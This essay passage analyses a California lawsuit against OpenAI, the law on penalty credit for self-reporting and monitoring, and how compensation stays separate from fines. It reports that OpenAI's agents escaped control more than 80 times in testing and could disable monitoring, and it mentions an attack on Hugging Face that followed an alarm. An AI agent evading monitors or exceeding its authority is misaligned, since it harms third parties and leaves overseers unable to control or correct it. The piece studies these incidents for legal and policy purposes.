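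The argument that every major lab faces the same problem both helps and hurts OpenAI. If other labs ran similar tests with similar safeguards, OpenAI was not unusually careless. But the argument also suggests that the industry knew about the danger. American courts have long treated common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to hear the forecasts. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the court still held the owners of these two tugs responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt new equipment.

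The complaint also draws on what OpenAI has disclosed. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that the complaint counts only 27 publicly disclosed incidents. OpenAI would have to explain the gap, though it doesn't prove concealment, since the two numbers may be based on different definitions. Boone adds that the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that its agents could disable monitoring.

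If voluntary disclosures become evidence in lawsuits, other companies' lawyers may advise them to publish less. But withholding information is also risky, because the state is also suing OpenAI over what it allegedly failed to disclose. A law could reduce this conflict by guaranteeing lower penalties for prompt disclosure while still letting the state use the information to demand repairs.

California's unfair competition law guarantees no such discount. A judge must weigh circumstances such as the seriousness, number and persistence of the violations, whether they were wilful, and the defendant's wealth, and can also consider other relevant circumstances, which could include self-reporting. OpenAI would struggle to claim full self-reporting credit for the attack by the sentencing guidelines' standard, because Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.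 The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated since.

How the court counts violations could matter more than any credit. The state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each, the maximum would be $400,000. If it instead counted one violation by each for every misled customer, a million such customers would raise the maximum to $5 billion, and even a 95% discount would leave $250 million. The state also wants restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and orders to change OpenAI's practices. For a company of OpenAI's size, those orders could easily matter more than the penalties.

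### Does credit reward paperwork?

A company can write policies, train its staff and appoint a compliance officer without changing how its engineers work. If courts give credit for these steps, they reward companies for looking safe. Florida's governor vetoed a safe-harbour bill for data breaches in 2024, arguing that it would encourage businesses to do the minimum.

Federal judges have rarely given this credit. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022) reports that only 11 of 4,946 organisations sentenced since fiscal year 1992 received the reduction for an effective programme. Because 89.6% had no programme, at most about 510 had one, and roughly 2% of those received the reduction.

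These figures are inconclusive because they cover only sentenced organisations. A company with policies that look impressive on paper might persuade prosecutors to drop or settle the case, and would then never appear in the data. The opposite worry is that a discount almost no company receives may not persuade companies to build better programmes. The Commission suggests that lacking a programme may contribute to prosecutions, but to test this it would need to know how many similar companies without convictions had one.

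The best reply to the objection that credit rewards paperwork is to require evidence that a safeguard works. An AI developer seeking credit for a monitor could show how many planted incidents it caught, how long staff took to stop them, and what happened after real alarms. The alarm that OpenAI's monitoring tool raised on 27 June would have counted in the company's favor and the decision to let the run continue would have counted against it, a difference that a written policy would not have revealed.

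Companies could still prepare for predictable tests, so an outsider should choose some of the planted incidents. Such testing would cost small developers proportionately more. The sentencing guidelines allow small organisations to use simpler methods if they show the same commitment, and a regulator could likewise accept fewer tests from a small developer whose systems can do less damage.

### Keeping compensation separate

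Another objection is that a discount for the company does nothing for the people it hurt. This is a fair criticism of Ohio's law, which can take away a customer's claim because the company followed a framework. The objection is much weaker when the law treats compensation and punishment separately.

The sentencing guidelines mostly keep compensation for victims separate from the fine. A court must reduce a fine that would leave the organisation unable to pay restitution. But the duty to compensate victims is not a reason to lower the fine within its range, and the court adds to the fine any gain from the offence that the organisation hasn't otherwise given up. The GDPR also gives victims a right to compensation, and the Court of Justice held in 2024 that courts need not use the factors for fines when they set the amount of compensation.

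Keeping the two separate also makes it easier to see why self-reporting deserves credit. Suppose the 100 lost records in the database case cost customers $2,000 each, or $200,000 in total, and there is a 20% chance that anyone traces the loss to the company. If it pays only compensation when caught, hiding the incident costs it $40,000 on average, much less than the harm. For the average to equal the harm, it must pay:

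$200,000 / 0.2 = $1 million

Of this, $200,000 compensates the customers and $800,000 is a penalty. If the company reports the incident itself, it is certain to pay the compensation, which equals the harm. The regulator can therefore waive the whole $800,000, and the company will still pay for all the harm it caused. To make reporting the better choice, the penalty for a hidden incident should be slightly higher than $800,000.

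Safeguards already save a company money by reducing the harm it must pay for, so this argument doesn't justify a discount merely for having them. But monitoring also creates evidence against the company that uses it, as OpenAI's alarms may do in California. Some credit for monitoring can offset that disadvantage, so that a company doesn't gain by not monitoring.

Separate compensation works only if victims can claim it. Restitution under California's unfair competition law returns only what a defendant took from people, so Hugging Face would probably need its own claim to recover the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. If an AI system subtly disadvantages thousands of job applicants, most of them may never know they have a claim.

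The argument also holds only if the company can pay. A start-up with $5 million in assets has little financial reason to care whether a disaster causes $50 million or $5 billion in damage, because either would bankrupt it. Penalty credit can't correct that, so regulators would have to require safeguards or insurance before the system is used.
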